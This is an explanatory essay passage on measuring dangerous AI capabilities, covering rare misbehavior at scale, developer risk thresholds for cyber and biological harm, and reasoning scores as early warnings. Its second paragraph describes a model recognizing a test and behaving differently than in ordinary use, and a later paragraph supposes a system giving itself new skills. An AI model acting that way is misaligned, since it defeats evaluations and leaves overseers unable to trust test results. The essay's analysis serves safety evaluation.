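Even a very weak tendency to misbehave can matter in a system that many people use. If a model misbehaves once in a million tasks and does ten million tasks a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. A tester who runs a thousand tasks will probably see nothing wrong.

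Greater capability can also make propensities harder to measure. A model with situational awareness may recognize a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Recognizing a test takes some reasoning, so good behavior on a test may be less reassuring when the model reasons well.

As a precaution, Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. Under this rule, a developer cannot dismiss a dangerous capability just because the model has behaved well so far. The developer needs strong protection against misuse and very good evidence that the model will behave as intended.

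### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Developers' safety rules set thresholds for particular kinds of harm instead of a single threshold for intelligence. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

In its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could give well-resourced attackers significant help if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial could not have settled whether the model had crossed that threshold, because it tested beginners on fairly simple tasks with a limited set of materials.

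Thresholds of this kind are useful because they lead to specific precautions. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. A company that knew only that its new model was more intelligent would not know which requests to refuse. Safeguards can also greatly change how much harm a user can do with a model without changing its reasoning score.

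But people can set thresholds only for dangers they have foreseen. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities and say the list is incomplete. Carlsmith adds that the tasks that bring power can change with technology and society. The ability to take over a social media platform would have been useless in 1980, so a list of dangerous abilities from that year would not have included it.

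### Reasoning as an early warning

This gap is the best argument for watching reasoning scores. Reasoning contributes something to most of the abilities in the table of dangers, so a large improvement in reasoning may raise several of them at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. Researchers have found a general factor in AI models' scores, which supports this. Two studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite also support it, since they found that AI systems' capabilities were highly correlated with the computing power used to train them.

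A system may also use one ability to acquire others. In Bostrom's account, a system very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself the social skills it lacked. Shevlane and colleagues consider the most capable models especially risky, partly because a model that does well at more tasks has more opportunities to cause harm.

An early warning does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 AI models will have a new dangerous ability, and that a sharp rise in reasoning scores counts as a warning. Scores rise sharply for 8 of those 10 models, but also for 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 35 models with a warning, 8 are dangerous (about 23 percent), compared with 2 of the 65 without one (about 3 percent). A warning would be a good reason to test a model thoroughly but a poor reason to ban it.

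Nobody knows the real figures, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models scored highly in biology well before there was any clear benefit to beginners in the laboratory, so those scores would be either a false alarm or a very early warning. Another model was far more persuasive than professionals but scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark also stops being useful as a warning once models saturate it, as Astra did with FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra's successor could be much better at mathematics and barely improve on that score.

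If all abilities rise together, a broad index should give a better warning than a reasoning score alone, because it depends less on the peculiarities of one test. Astra may be an exception. At first it scored no higher than the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but its ARC-AGI-3 score was far above Sol's, and OpenAI placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The reasoning score would have been a better warning than the broader index, but ARC Prize published Astra's scores on September 3, two days after OpenAI announced the cybersecurity result, which was too late to warn the public.
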